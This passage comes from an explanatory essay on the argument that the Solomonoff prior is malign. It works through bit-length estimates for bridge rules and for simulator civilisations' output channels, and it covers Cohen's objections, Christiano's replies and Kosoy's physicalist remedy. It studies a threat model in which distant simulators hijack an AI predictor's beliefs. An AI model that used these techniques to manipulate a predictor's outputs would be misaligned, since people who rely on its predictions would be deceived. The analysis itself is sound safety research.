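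| A voltage in a moving wire | Decoding | 14, plus code | Length of the code |
| The data format | Decoding | Unknown | Where along its route the program reads the data |

The 82 bits specify a position within a layer ten kilometres thick around the Earth's surface, and the 79 bits specify a time within the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang. The interval between readings needs 37 bits because a program that reads 86 billion bits in a row must not drift by more than half a bit over the day. No real clock is that regular, so the shortest program would probably keep time using changes in the signal itself, as electronic receivers do.

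The six addresses add up to 296 bits, almost the same number needed to specify an arbitrary cell and tick in the invented grid. But this total leaves out the length of the code that recognises stars and planets. Hutter's estimate leaves it out too. He says only that the physics provides the dates by which to sort the stars, but the program has to pick out the stars from the raw state of every particle before it can sort them.

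Plain coordinates don't need any such code. Specifying a point in the visible universe to the nearest centimetre takes 288 bits, compared with 160 for star, planet and place on Earth combined. A list of stars and planets therefore shortens the description only if the code that recognises them takes fewer than 128 bits. That seems possible for something as conspicuous as a star. A list of cameras would save much less. If there are ten billion cameras, a place on the list takes 33 bits instead of the 82 for coordinates, so the code that recognises a camera would have to take fewer than 49 bits.

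With plain coordinates for everything, the addresses come to 424 bits, so the total for a camera in the visible universe is probably between 300 and 420 bits. These numbers are fairly robust, because a thousandfold error in the number of stars changes them by only ten bits. The size of the universe could change them more. Hutter notes that, according to inflation models, the whole universe is vastly larger than the visible part. If it is 2^n times as large, a plain address needs n more bits, and the value of n is unknown.

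Randomness could add even more to the description length. Hutter counts quantum randomness as a separate term and expects it to be huge, but most of it should cancel between the two hypotheses, like the camera noise.

The length of the decoding rule is much harder to estimate. Christiano once put the share of output rules that read a particular camera at one in 2^1000, and the share that read the highest-energy events at one in 2^600. He described the first number as arbitrary and offered the second only as a possibility. Taken literally, the camera figure would leave roughly 580 to 700 bits for the decoding rule after subtracting the bits for the addresses. If the data passes through a convenient wire, and the code for reading it takes 100 or 200 bits, the whole bridge rule comes to between about 400 and 640 bits. Within the visible universe, the uncertainty about decoding is therefore larger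 than the uncertainty about the address.

Hutter calls the information needed for localisation tiny, and it is tiny compared with his estimate for the laws of physics. He guesses that a program for the known laws would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. Even the shorter version is 16,000 bits long, so 111 bits to locate an observer adds less than 1%. If he is right about the physics, the laws of a simulators' universe as simple as the Game of Life would be thousands of bits shorter than ours, and the length of the bridge rule would hardly matter. It matters most when the simulators' laws take about as many bits to describe as ours, because a few hundred bits can then decide which hypothesis is shorter.

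But simulators with physics like ours can't use Xu's 16-bit rule, since their universe has no cells to read. Their shortest bridge rule also has to specify a physical quantity, average it over a region and compare it with a threshold. A fair comparison would count this code under both hypotheses. The extra code for the camera would then consist of its address, motion and data format, which could still take several hundred bits.

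In a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy considers bridge rules the main source of the simulators' advantage. She argues that any predictor whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations needs such rules, and that simulator hypotheses gain their advantage by specifying them in fewer bits. Her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, has no bridge rules, which she expects to remove the simulators' "astronomical advantage" without eliminating their hypotheses. An AI could then protect itself by acting only when every hypothesis with a reasonable share of the weight agrees. Christiano replied that eliminating bridge rules would remove only one of the simulators' several advantages. He estimated that a safeguard of that kind works only if the true hypothesis is no more than about 30 bits longer than the simulators'.

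## How simulators can make their channel cheap to describe

Simulators choose an output channel that a short bridge rule can read, and they only have to weigh the rule's length against the effort of controlling the channel. People who build cameras care about things like price and picture quality, and don't try to keep a camera's description short in terms of fundamental physics. The hundreds of bits that a program needs to find and read a camera are therefore a side effect of design choices made for other reasons.

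Christiano has very little doubt that this makes the simulators' bridge rule far shorter than the camera's. A camera is one of many things a civilisation can control, so the rule for reading it is one of the rules simulators could exploit. They use the shortest rule they can manage, while the natural hypothesis has to include the rule for the one camera people happened to build. When a critic objected that awkward channels are a problem for both hypotheses, Christiano replied that simulators can look for the least awkward one.

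The inductor's own engineers could also try to put a sensor in a place that is easy to describe in terms of the true physics, but they would first need to know the shortest description of that physics. In Christiano's story, the simulators have worked out the shortest description of their own universe's physics and can spend billions of years planning the channel.

If the simulators' universe has the same laws as ours, they can match the camera simply by building replicas of it and its wiring and running the data through them. The camera's decoding rule then works in their universe at the same length. They can shorten their bridge rule further by choosing a better place, number or encoding, and only the greater age and size of their world could lengthen it.

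### Landmarks

In the invented grid, a pointer takes 200 bits for an arbitrary cell and about five for the starting cell. Simulators can shorten the description of their channel by travelling to the starting cell and writing their data there, which leaves the rest of the universe for other uses. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that weight falls so quickly with each extra bit that a few very small regions may provide most of the available influence. Christiano adds that the inhabitants might come to treat such places as sacred.

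The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the advantage of a landmark with a world that contains a copy of *Hamlet* on a large pedestal and, next to it, a library of every possible book of some greater length. The text of the play also appears inside many of the library's books, but a program that prints the play is probably reading the copy on the pedestal, because the instructions for finding that copy are much shorter.

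Carlsmith also describes a landmark that looks like any other cell. The program already contains a bit string encoding the laws of physics, and its pointer could use that string as coordinates. If the laws of the invented grid took 200 bits, those bits would also pick out a cell, and the pointer would need only the few bits for the instruction "use the laws as the address". Carlsmith mentions the trick as a reason to doubt that physics and pointer are always separate parts of a program. Simulators who knew the shortest code for their own laws could find that cell and write there too.

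### Copies

Simulators who can't reach a landmark can write the same data in many places. Suppose there are N possible places, and a pointer to any one of them takes log₂(N) bits. If k of these places hold the same data, then k different programs print it. Each pointer contributes a factor of 1/N to its program's weight, so together they contribute k/N. A single pointer of log₂(N/k) bits would contribute the same amount, so each doubling of the number of copies saves one bit. In the invented grid, where pointing to an arbitrary cell takes 200 bits, a million copies reduce this to about 180.

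The pointer also has to give a starting tick, which takes another 100 bits, so the grid has 2^300 possible starting points. But each recording takes up room, which limits the number of copies. If a program reads the same cell at every tick, a one-day camera recording of 86 billion bits occupies that cell for 86 billion ticks. Copies in the same cell can't overlap, so at most about one starting point in 86 billion can begin a copy. Even if simulators filled the universe's whole history with recordings, the pointer would still need log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits.

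| What the simulators write | Bits for the pointer |
|---|---|
| One copy at an arbitrary cell and tick | 300 |
| A million copies | 280 |
| A trillion copies | 260 |
| Copies filling a billionth of all cells and ticks | 66 |
| Copies filling a thousandth of all cells and ticks | 46 |
| One copy in the starting cell, beginning at a power of two | about 15 |

Filling a billionth of the universe with copies takes a vast amount of construction, and the pointer is still about 50 bits longer than the pointer to a single copy in the right cell. Making many copies is therefore mainly useful where the simulators can't reach a landmark.

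This arithmetic first came up in a separate debate about which observer in a universe one should expect to be. The programmer Hal Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, argues that even exact copies of a pattern add to its weight under the universal prior, because that weight is the fraction of all programs that output the pattern.

Wei Dai applies the same idea to simulators. In a comment that *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes, he imagines a civilisation that runs a trillion replicas of our world at once, which would shorten the pointer by 40 bits. Dai thinks such numbers would more than make up for the civilisations that never run replicas. He also notes that simulators can stop a replica some time after interfering with it and use the computing power for a new one. The new replica follows our real history up to the present, so the number of replicas that match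 our observations doesn't fall as the observations accumulate.

Copies also shorten the natural hypothesis, by about seven bits if the camera's data passes through a hundred wires and backup disks that equally short rules can read. To shorten it by 40 bits, the camera's owners would have to keep about a trillion backups.

### Size and duration

One large target can have the same effect as many small copies. In the forum discussion *Weighting the probability of being a mind*, a commenter estimates that locating a two-kilogram computer takes one bit less than locating either of the one-kilogram computers made by slicing it in half. Another participant objects that this depends on how the program identifies the computer. If the program has to give the computer's dimensions or list its particles, the larger one may take more bits.

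Carlsmith raises a similar objection to Christiano's claim that a computer with wires two atoms thick has as much weight as two computers with wires one atom thick. He sees no reason why the shortest rules should pick among atoms rather than, say, among computers. Larger size therefore shortens the description only for rules that point to a place and read whatever is there.

For such rules it can be very large. Christiano suggests writing the data in star-sized clumps of matter. An object a billion metres across, a little smaller than the Sun, is 10^13 times as wide as a wire a tenth of a millimetre thick. Pointing to it takes about 43 fewer bits in each of the three dimensions, or 130 in total. The channel would be slow, since light takes more than three seconds to cross the object. If each bit took that long to write, the one-day camera recording would take about 9,000 years, which is a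 short time for a civilisation that plans over billions of years.

Data that lasts a long time also needs a less precise pointer. In *Re*, a mailing list reply, Finney (2008) argues that a stored recording of someone's brain activity could have vastly more weight than the living brain. A program that scans the brain has to start at the right moment, whereas one that scans the recording can start at any time while the recording exists. If the brain scan has to begin within a particular millisecond and the recording lasts a thousand years, specifying when to start takes about 45 fewer bits for the recording.

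Simulators can take advantage of this by laying the data out in space, one bit after another, and preserving it. The program then reads from successive places instead of reading one place over time, so it needs a direction and a spacing but hardly any information about time.

### The smallest units

Place, number and size affect the pointer, while the length of the decoding rule depends on the physical medium the simulators write in. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview by the AI researcher Daniel Filan, Kosoy describes simulators who write their output in their universe's equivalent of electron spins. A rule that reads a basic physical variable can be short, whereas camera pixels are very complex to describe in terms of physics. Kosoy suggests that the simpler bridge rule might be a hundred bits shorter, which would multiply the program's weight by 2^100, or about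 10^30.

Smaller units take more bits to locate. An atom is about a millionth as wide as the wire in the camera, so a pointer to a particular atom takes about 60 more bits than a pointer to the wire, which is more than half of Kosoy's hundred bits. The simulators can avoid the extra 60 bits by setting 10^18 atoms (about a tenth of a milligram, if they are iron) to the same value, so that reading any one of them gives the right bit.

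Simulators can also keep their channel regular, because describing exceptions takes extra code. In Finney's example, thousands of neurons in a woman called Alice lose their normal connections but still fire correctly because cosmic rays happen to strike them at the right moments. A program that tracks the normal connections between neurons no longer gives the right output, and Finney estimates that adapting it to treat the strikes as normal signals would take at least hundreds of bits. A real camera also has irregularities, such as a drifting clock and data packets that arrive out of order. Its owners tolerate them because other machines clean up the data, but the natural hypothesis may need code to do the same cleaning.

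### Breaking nature's records

Some short programs search for the place where a quantity is greatest and read the data there. Simulators can control what these programs print by producing a more extreme value of that quantity than any found in nature. Christiano suggests a physics experiment that causes unprecedented high-energy interactions, with the experimenters controlling some detail of each event to encode a bit. His figures, which are illustrative and not estimates, would give the simulators a 400-bit advantage over the camera.

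Simulators need a record that takes little code to define and that they can break, but beating nature may be difficult. In 1991 a detector in Utah recorded a cosmic ray with tens of millions of times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator ever built. In a universe with a hot beginning, the highest energies probably occurred before any life existed, so the search rule would also need a starting time. People have done better with cold, cooling atoms to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, which is colder than any natural place astronomers have found. But temperature describes many particles together, so it probably takes more code to define than the energy of a single event.

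The simulators can also use several methods at once, because most of the work is in deciding what to write, and once they have the data they can send it through many channels. This adds little weight when one channel is much easier to describe than the others. For example, sixteen channels with 40-bit rules have the same total weight as one with a 36-bit rule, which is negligible next to a channel with a 20-bit rule. The main benefit is that the simulators don't have to rely on one guess about which channel a program reads, though critics doubt that they could make any useful guess. Where two rules would require different values in the same place, Christiano suggests that the simulators choose between the rules at random, in proportion to the rules' weights.

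### Comparing shares

Christiano offers a test based on programs that look for interesting structures in a universe and read data from one of them. The test doesn't depend on landmarks or broken records. If the simulators devote a larger share of their universe's interesting structures to the camera's data than our universe does, he thinks that alone may be enough for them to win. As with copies, the result depends on the fraction of the available places that hold the data.

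For example, suppose that a program can recognise data streams and that our universe contains a billion of them, one of which is the camera's. Choosing the camera's stream takes 30 bits. If one stream in a million in the simulators' universe carries the same data, choosing a suitable one takes 20 bits, ten fewer than in our universe.

Christiano concedes that the camera has the advantages of existing earlier in history and in a world with fewer interesting things to choose from. The second advantage could be large. If the simulators' civilisation has 10^30 data streams, picking out a single copy of the camera's data takes about 100 bits. To match the camera's 30 bits, the simulators need 10^21 copies. That is only a billionth of their streams, so a bigger world also gives them more streams in which to put copies. Our own universe may become just as busy in the future, in which case the natural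 hypothesis needs some extra code to restrict the search to early times.

Writing late adds the most to the description length when the data is present only briefly. Suppose the simulators write 10^20 years after the start of their universe, about seven billion times as late as our camera. Picking out an arbitrary second then takes 33 more bits than it does for the camera. If the data remains in place for a tenth of the universe's whole age, the pointer doesn't have to pick out a second, so those extra bits aren't needed. Christiano expects both of the camera's advantages to be minor. They would be minor against a gap of 400 bits, but 33 bits could easily decide a closer contest.

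The test also depends on what counts as an interesting structure. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can identify the shortest ways of picking things out of a universe. In one example, God creates ten people in a row of rooms. The rooms are numbered from left to right with the first ten primes, and the people's hats get larger from right to left. A singing pigeon sits on every second hat, and one of the pigeons will later invent advanced AI. The shortest pointer might use the primes, the hats, the pigeons or something nobody has thought of, so nobody can say which person has the most weight. This makes any specific estimate of the simulators' advantage hard to trust.

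But the simulators' channel only needs a shorter description than the camera's. Christiano challenges critics to describe a plausible rule that prints the camera's data and is at least as simple as any rule he can find that prints data under a civilisation's control. The simulators may be able to meet this challenge even if the critics propose a rule that reads the first structure of some kind ever to appear. They arrive late, so they can't be first to make something that nature or earlier life has already made, but they can invent a new kind of structure and make the first one. The natural hypothesis needs a short definition of a kind of structure of which this particular camera was the first, and the simulators can choose a kind with a shorter definition.

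### Early, fast and late channels

Many of the simplest channels begin before anyone can control them. Simulators can avoid this problem by using a channel that starts at a late, round-numbered time or when a trigger pattern appears. Specifying either takes a few bits, probably fewer than specifying the camera's starting time.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* also considers channels that are too far away. Most of our universe is beyond the reach of any signal from Earth, so most of the simple ways to read data from it may be outside our control. How much this matters depends on the universe's laws. In the invented grid, suppose that nothing moves faster than one cell per tick and everything grows from the starting cell. A civilisation that appears at tick T is then at most T cells from the starting cell, and can send something back there by about tick 2T. In our universe, the accelerating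 expansion of space puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, and a landmark could be among them. If only one simple channel in a million is within reach, and the reachable ones are no harder to describe than the rest, the simulators lose about 20 bits.

Other channels may change too quickly for simulators to control. A short program might read a cell at every tick, which is faster than simulators inside that universe can compute the data for a simulated Earth. They can compute and store the data in advance, but they may still be unable to set a cell to an arbitrary value at every tick. In the Game of Life, for example, engineers often send signals as gliders, small patterns that move diagonally across the grid. Gliders following each other along the same path interfere unless they are at least 14 ticks apart. The simulators would then target programs that read less often. An instruction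 to read every sixteenth tick takes only a few more bits than one to read every tick.

A pointer to a very late time may be long. Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* attributes this objection to the AI researcher Abram Demski and infers that the simulators probably have to evolve fairly quickly. It adds that simple ways around the problem tend to create another one. For instance, a program could wait until it detects intelligent life before it starts reading. But it would then need a definition of intelligence, and the natural hypothesis could use the same definition to find the inductor directly.

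A round starting time avoids this, because the program doesn't need to recognise anything. The simulators only need to be in control at a suitable moment. If they control the channel from tick T to tick 1,000T, they control it at about ten powers of two. The history of the invented grid has 100 powers of two, so specifying a suitable one takes about three bits, plus a few for the instruction. If their civilisation lasts only 1% as long as it took to appear, the chance that its lifetime includes any power of two is about one in seventy, and specifying the start time takes about 13 bits. So Demski's objection is serious mainly for short-lived civilisations, and for replicas like Wei Dai's if the simulators let each one reach the camera's first bit at an arbitrary time.

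### A theory without bridge rules

Kosoy thinks the simulators' advantage comes mainly from shorter bridge rules, and explains it to Filan from the AI's point of view. Under the natural hypothesis, it is arbitrary that the AI sees the world from this camera and not from the position of some other agent or a clump of dust in space, so the hypothesis has to include this fact. Under the simulator hypothesis, the AI sees the world from this camera because the simulators wanted to influence this AI.

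She thinks the underlying mistake is to judge hypotheses by how simply they describe an agent's observations. In her example, someone covers an AI's camera with a towel, so every pixel goes black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss this at once, since a covered camera is physically unremarkable and complicated to describe in physical terms. But "all pixels are black" is a very short condition in terms of the AI's observations, so the hypothesis takes only slightly more bits than ordinary physics.

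In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, a hypothesis describes the universe without reference to the agent. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in the hypothetical universe where that code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. The hypothesis therefore doesn't need to specify a camera's location or a rule for turning voltages into bits.

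Simulators could still run the AI's code on their own computers and feed it the camera's data, so some simulator hypotheses would survive, though without the advantage of a shorter bridge rule. Kosoy also conjectures, without proof, that an AI and its users who all reasoned in this way would reach the same beliefs, because none of them would treat their own viewpoint as special.

Christiano thinks simulators would keep some advantages, including the ability to concentrate on the decisions that matter most. In the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy asks what is left besides the laws of physics once the bridge rules are gone, and what a simulator hypothesis could explain about those laws that the true hypothesis doesn't. But the simulators' laws may be hundreds of bits shorter than ours, and that advantage doesn't depend on a bridge rule.

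Christiano's preferred remedy is for the agent to choose actions by their effects on what it values, and to use the universal prior only to learn how its decisions relate to those effects. Simulators might then dominate the predictions of the agent's experiences without dominating its choices.

These remedies replace the inductor or change its task, so they don't shorten the natural hypothesis under the universal prior itself. Kosoy mentions that the count might still change if an agent that starts with ordinary hypotheses about its observations finds a physicalist hypothesis among them and starts reasoning as a physicalist. Such a hypothesis has to contain the agent's own source code. An agent that uses the exact universal prior can't write that code down, because no finite program computes the prior. But Kosoy thinks an agent with access to a computer that can run a short version of its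 code might manage it.

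## Whether simulators can know which channel is read

Simulators can't tell from inside their universe which part of it a program reads. The AI researcher Michael Cohen argued in 2021 that this defeats Christiano's argument, because a civilisation can't control an output if it can't discover the output's source. If he is right, a landmark or a star-sized clump of matter is no better a place to write than anywhere else.

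### A tape that leaves no trace

Cohen describes each program as a Turing machine with several tapes. An input tape supplies random bits, one or more work tapes hold the machine's computation, and an output tape receives the bits that the inductor compares with the data. If the machine runs a universe, that universe and its inhabitants are on the work tapes.

Each entry in the machine's table specifies how to change the work tapes and, separately, whether to write a bit on the output tape. The machine never reads the output tape, so nothing on it can affect the work tapes. Two machines with the same work-tape instructions but different output instructions therefore run the same universe. Their inhabitants make the same observations, so they cannot determine by experiment which machine they are in.

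Christiano accepts this much. In his story the simulators work on the project indefinitely and never get any feedback on whether it succeeds.

Cohen lets the inhabitants infer from their existence that, if someone is running their program to make predictions, its output has matched that person's data so far. Otherwise, that person would have stopped running it. Christiano doesn't rely on this inference. The universal prior includes every program, whether or not anyone runs it, and he considers programs that haven't produced any output when the civilisation appears.

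Cohen also draws a stronger conclusion from the hidden tape. He argues that because the output instructions are independent of the physics, no place in the universe looks more likely than any other to be the source of the output. Even a state that organises most of the activity on the work tapes is no more likely than any other state to write the output. Cohen calls it a superstition for simulators to write their data at a landmark, and doing so would help them only in the programs where the superstition happened to be correct.

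Cohen even thinks that simple regions are the least likely sources of the output. Simulators have influence only if their program still has a lot of weight after the inductor has seen the data, so it must be among the shortest programs that print the data. Cohen argues that if the data came from a simple region, a much simpler machine could have printed them. The output must therefore depend on the most complex features of the universe, such as the development of the civilisation, and controlling those would take a lot of resources.

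This last step is mistaken because a cell with a simple location can have complex contents. The starting cell of a grid is easy to specify, but if a civilisation writes a camera's recording there, the cell's history becomes as complex as the recording. A simpler machine can't use the short description of the cell's position to produce that recording.

### 3^80 possibilities

Cohen's example is a machine with ten states, an input tape and two work tapes, where each tape uses two symbols. A state and three symbols can occur in 80 combinations, and for each one the machine must be told to output 0, output 1 or output nothing. This gives 3^80 possible sets of output instructions, or about 1.5 × 10^38, so specifying one takes 127 bits. Even if the inhabitants knew everything else about the machine, they would have no reason to prefer one set to another.

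He then applies a general result about guessing a value drawn at random from a known distribution. On average, the logarithm of the probability that a guesser gives to the true value can't be higher than minus the entropy of the distribution, which measures in bits how unpredictable the value is. In Cohen's example the entropy is 127 bits, and any guess has one chance in 3^80 of being right, so a civilisation that thinks about the problem for billions of years does no better than someone flipping coins. Cohen compares this to the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all search methods perform equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem.

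The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't favour the camera, because the natural hypothesis needs a particular set of output instructions too. If every set has the same share of the weight, a program that reads the camera needs the same 127 bits as one that reads the simulators' channel, so those bits cancel. The simulator hypothesis would then have no advantage in the bridge rule, and it would still need extra bits for the action and the target string. So Cohen's argument would seriously weaken the case for the simulator hypothesis if every channel the simulators could control took as many bits to read as the camera.

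When the shares are unequal, entropy is a poor measure of what simulators can achieve. Suppose one simple reading rule has a share of 2^−20, about one in a million, and the rest is spread evenly over 2^400 complicated rules, one of which reads the camera. The entropy is almost exactly 400 bits, so nobody can reliably guess which rule a randomly chosen program uses. But simulators who write where the simple rule reads have a share of 2^−20, against the camera's 2^−400, which puts them 380 bits ahead even though their guess is almost always wrong.

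The result also concerns a single guess, whereas simulators can write on many channels at once.

### Rules that could read a camera

Christiano points out that none of the 3^80 sets of instructions would read a camera. Each instruction depends only on the machine's state and the symbols under its heads at one moment. To run the universe, the machine has to move its heads over all of it repeatedly. An instruction to write 1 in state 7 whenever both work tapes show a 1 would therefore print bits from all over the universe, starting long before anyone built a camera. In most cases the inhabitants couldn't control this output either.

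The machine needs more states to read from one place at suitable times, because it must keep track of the place, wait for the right moment and work out which bit to print. The inhabitants still can't detect any of this, because they experience only the changes in their physics, however many steps the machine takes between changes.

But the reading rules no longer have equal shares once a program can have added states. In Cohen's ten-state machine, each table entry takes about ten bits, including the output instruction. Each state has eight entries, so adding one state takes up to about 80 bits, and a rule that needs five more states than another can be up to about 400 bits longer. Reading a hard drive would take many more states than printing the value of a starting cell.

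This also answers a question Cohen put to Christiano. If some of the simulators' actions work better than others, he asked, what information about the output are they using, and how did they get it? They can't get it by observation, but simulators who understand their own physics can estimate the weight of each reading rule by reasoning, because the weight follows from the definition of the universal prior and the choice of language. In the same way, we can work out that seven is the most likely total of two dice without seeing the throw.

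Simulators may still estimate the weights badly, because they could be wrong about which languages inductors use, and no general method can confirm that a description is the shortest possible. If they choose a worse channel as a result, they lose the difference in length between its rule and the shortest rule they could have exploited. For example, if they choose a channel with a 45-bit rule and overlook one with a 30-bit rule, they lose 15 bits.

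The improbability of the simulators guessing the right channel adds no further bits, because the length of the rule already accounts for it. If the rule is 45 bits long, a program with the simulators' physics has a 2^−45 chance of reading that channel. Adding another 45 bits for a lucky guess would count the same improbability twice.

### Exchanging 0 and 1

Cohen has another argument that the simulators are helpless, which doesn't depend on the number of possible instructions. Swapping 0 and 1 in all of a machine's write instructions gives an equally likely machine that runs the same universe and prints the opposite bits. If the inhabitants value a 1 as the next bit of output at 100 and a 0 at nothing, every action has the same expected value, because whatever they do, each machine that prints a 1 has a twin that prints a 0.

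Christiano agrees that nobody on the work tapes can increase the share of strings that begin with 1, or the share of 1s in a typical string. But simulators have the more specific goal of getting an inductor who has already seen a certain recording to expect a certain bit next.

In his example they send the data as photons of two frequencies, one for 1 and the other for 0. Say the camera has recorded 0110 so far and the simulators want the inductor to predict a 1 next, so they send 01101. Half of the programs that read the photons, by weight, decode them as intended and print 01101. The other half swap the frequencies and print 10010. The inductor discards those that swap the frequencies at the first bit, and the rest all predict a 1.

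A wrong guess about the encoding therefore never adds weight to the opposite prediction, because it produces an inverted string that doesn't fit the camera's recording. The inverted programs would matter to an inductor whose data began 1001, and they would lead that inductor to expect a 0. The effects balance over all possible strings, as Cohen's argument requires, but an inductor with a particular recording is affected only by the programs that fit that recording.

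Losing half the weight is equivalent to adding one bit to the length of the simulator hypothesis. The natural hypothesis also needs one bit to specify which of two voltages in the camera's wire means 1. The symmetry therefore doesn't change the difference in length between the two hypotheses.

Cohen said he would agree with Christiano if the simulators knew that their machine had already printed the camera's data, and asked what happens if they don't know. Whether they know makes no difference to the inductor, which has already excluded programs that haven't printed the data. The simulators can therefore plan for the remaining programs without knowing whether they are in one.

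### Outweighing the camera

The simulators' universe appears in infinitely many programs, which all have the same physics and differ in what they read from it, so asking which channel is the true one is slightly misleading. Christiano says that the simulators care about the total weight of the programs that print the string they want, including the false bit at the end, and not about "their" machine. They compare that total with the weight of the programs that predict the true bit for the ordinary reason.

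Suppose that the rule for the simulators' channel takes 60 bits and the rule for the camera takes 400. Of the programs with the simulators' physics, only about one in 2^60 (roughly 10^18) reads the chosen channel. In the others, the simulators' effort has no effect on the inductor's predictions. But only one in 2^400 of the programs with our physics reads the camera, and the inductor discards nearly all the others too. The simulators therefore have a 340-bit advantage on the bridge rule, even though they are almost certain that any given program reads something other than their channel.

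Cohen doubted that sensible agents would act on such a poor guess. A sensible agent choosing between a sure reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1 wouldn't flip a coin and, if it landed heads, treat the uncertain reward as a sure 1. He thought Christiano's simulators did something similar when they picked a possible output rule and acted as if it were the real one.

Christiano replied that simulators who want to influence the universal prior can do at least as well as choosing a channel at random, since that strategy is available to them. He expected them to do many orders of magnitude better, because they can ignore the vast majority of rules, which have no chance of printing anything an inductor would care about.

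The reply is convincing for simulators who already want this influence. In Cohen's example, the sure reward is a good alternative to the gamble, but simulators who have set aside effort for influencing the prior have no sure way to use it. They might still prefer to use that effort for something else, and the share of civilisations that do so should be counted under action. Not knowing which channel is read matters there too, because a project with no feedback may be harder to justify.

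Simulators might also try to simulate an inductor and watch what its programs read, instead of guessing. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* explains that this would be difficult because the simulated inductor would have to run the simulators' own universe as one of its programs. That copy would run more slowly than the original, because each level of simulation also has to compute many irrelevant things, such as distant galaxies. By the time the simulators saw a program read from a place in the copy, the corresponding moment in their own universe would be long past.

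According to the same post, however, finding the channel is the easier part of the simulators' task, since they could guess that a program will keep using a channel it has used before. Predicting events far enough ahead to know what they want to write would probably be much harder, according to the post. A commenter on the post objects that one can influence a selection process without reproducing it. For example, an expert competing with nine others for a government's trust can guess how the government will judge them without building a second government.

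### What Cohen granted

Cohen accepted during the exchange that some reading rules need fewer added states than others, and that the inhabitants of a work tape can make a particular string more likely to appear in the output. A machine's output probably has a fairly short description in terms of the universe it runs. If the inhabitants write a certain 1,000-bit string somewhere, programs that print that string or simple variations on it become more common.

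The effect can be large. A program needs about 1,000 bits to contain a random 1,000-bit string. If the string is written somewhere in the universe that the program runs, and the instructions for finding and reading it take 200 bits, the program can be 800 bits shorter. Cohen said he hadn't been quite right to describe the inhabitants as completely uncertain about the output, though he thought they had very little information about it.

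Cohen still thought it would give them extremely limited and imprecise influence. He gave the example of someone who wants an inductor to conclude that virtue pays. This person could try to reward virtuous people and hope that the output somehow reflected it, but would have no better plan. That seems right for such a vague message. But the simulators in Christiano's argument have a definite string to write, the camera's recording followed by a false prediction, and Cohen had just granted that writing a definite string makes it more likely to appear.

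His original claim that simulators can't exercise deliberate control therefore fails, although they can't observe the output. They can still favour the channels with the shortest rules, and they lose weight only to the extent that they misjudge those rules. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists six obstacles for simulators, including the need for enough computing power and for an interest in other universes, but not ignorance of the output channel.

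Cohen still rejects Christiano's conclusion. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. They think all six are flawed, including Christiano's, which they call the Cartesian Demon Argument.

In the 2021 exchange, Cohen still objected to the comparison with the camera's share of all reading rules. Even a perfectly controlled channel affects our inductor only if the simulators choose to send the data from our camera. In his view, they must single out this camera from everything else they might imitate, just as the natural hypothesis must, so the bits for specifying the camera appear on both sides and cancel. Christiano replied that the simulators choose only from the predictions they would want to influence, a far smaller set than all the places a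 program could read. This disagreement would remain even if the simulators knew which channel a program read, because it concerns how many bits they need to specify the target string.

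## The cost of deciding to act and of choosing the right data

Besides physics and a bridge rule, the simulator hypothesis needs simulators who decide to write on their channel and choose to write our camera's data.

### Willingness in bits

If simulators act in 1% of cases, specifying that they act adds about 7 bits to the description length. If they act in one case per thousand, it adds 10. Christiano uses the second figure to illustrate how few bits an unlikely plan adds, and thinks the true share is much higher. He argues that although nobody can predict what a civilisation will do, it is much easier to put a lower limit on the chance that it does something it has a plausible motive for.

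Cohen accepts the arithmetic but warns against dismissing ten bits just because whole programs are much longer, since only the difference in length between the two hypotheses matters. He estimates 15 bits for the decision to send the kind of data that important inductors receive, which means about one civilisation in 33,000 would do so. He thinks an hour's reflection might easily move this estimate to anywhere from 8 to 35 bits. He adds 5 bits for the decision to distort the data later, making 20 bits in total, or one civilisation in a million. Christiano calls this surprisingly low, though not indefensible.

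Both men are guessing at the number of bits, which has no upper limit. Every tenfold drop in the share of simulators who act adds 3.3 bits, and if no civilisation ever acts, the simulator hypothesis has no weight. Christiano's main uncertainty about the whole argument is whether any advanced civilisation would want to act.

Some reading rules avoid most of the penalty for civilisations that choose not to act. Suppose a universe contains a million civilisations and one in a thousand of them acts. A program that reads near one civilisation has a one in a thousand chance of finding a signal, so it loses about ten bits. A program that searches the whole universe for something only deliberate effort produces, such as a record-breaking burst of energy, will find one of the thousand civilisations that act. Christiano makes this point about programs that look for beacons. The argument requires a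 universe where many civilisations arise separately and don't all make the same decision.

### Acting only some of the time

Simulators can also save resources by deciding at random whether to act. In Christiano's story, a civilisation that acts with a probability of 1% gives up 7 bits and cuts its expected use of resources to a hundredth. He thinks this is worthwhile because influence doesn't fall in proportion to weight. If the odds favour the simulators over the natural hypothesis by k to one, the simulators hold k/(k + 1) of the two hypotheses' combined weight.

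The table starts from a lead of 1,000 to one for simulators who always act.

| How often they act | Bits lost | Odds for the simulators | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Half the time | 1 | 500 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 1 to 10 | 9.1% |

Simulators with a large lead can therefore act rarely and lose very little. With a lead of X bits, they still hold half the weight if they act in only 2^(−X) of cases. Christiano concludes that anyone who grants them such a lead but expects the natural hypothesis to win must believe they act even less often.

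Cohen objects that randomising lowers the benefit along with the cost. If a pair of shoes isn't worth $100 to someone, a 1% chance of getting them isn't worth $1. In general, flipping a coin to choose between two plans can't be worth more than following the better plan.

Whether this applies depends on where the randomness comes from. Suppose the simulators live in a single deterministic program and base their decision on something that only looks random to them, such as a distant digit of √2. The program then has only one outcome. There is a 99% chance that the simulators do nothing and the inductor discards the program, and a 1% chance that they act and hold 99.9% of the weight. Their expected share is about 1%, as with the shoes.

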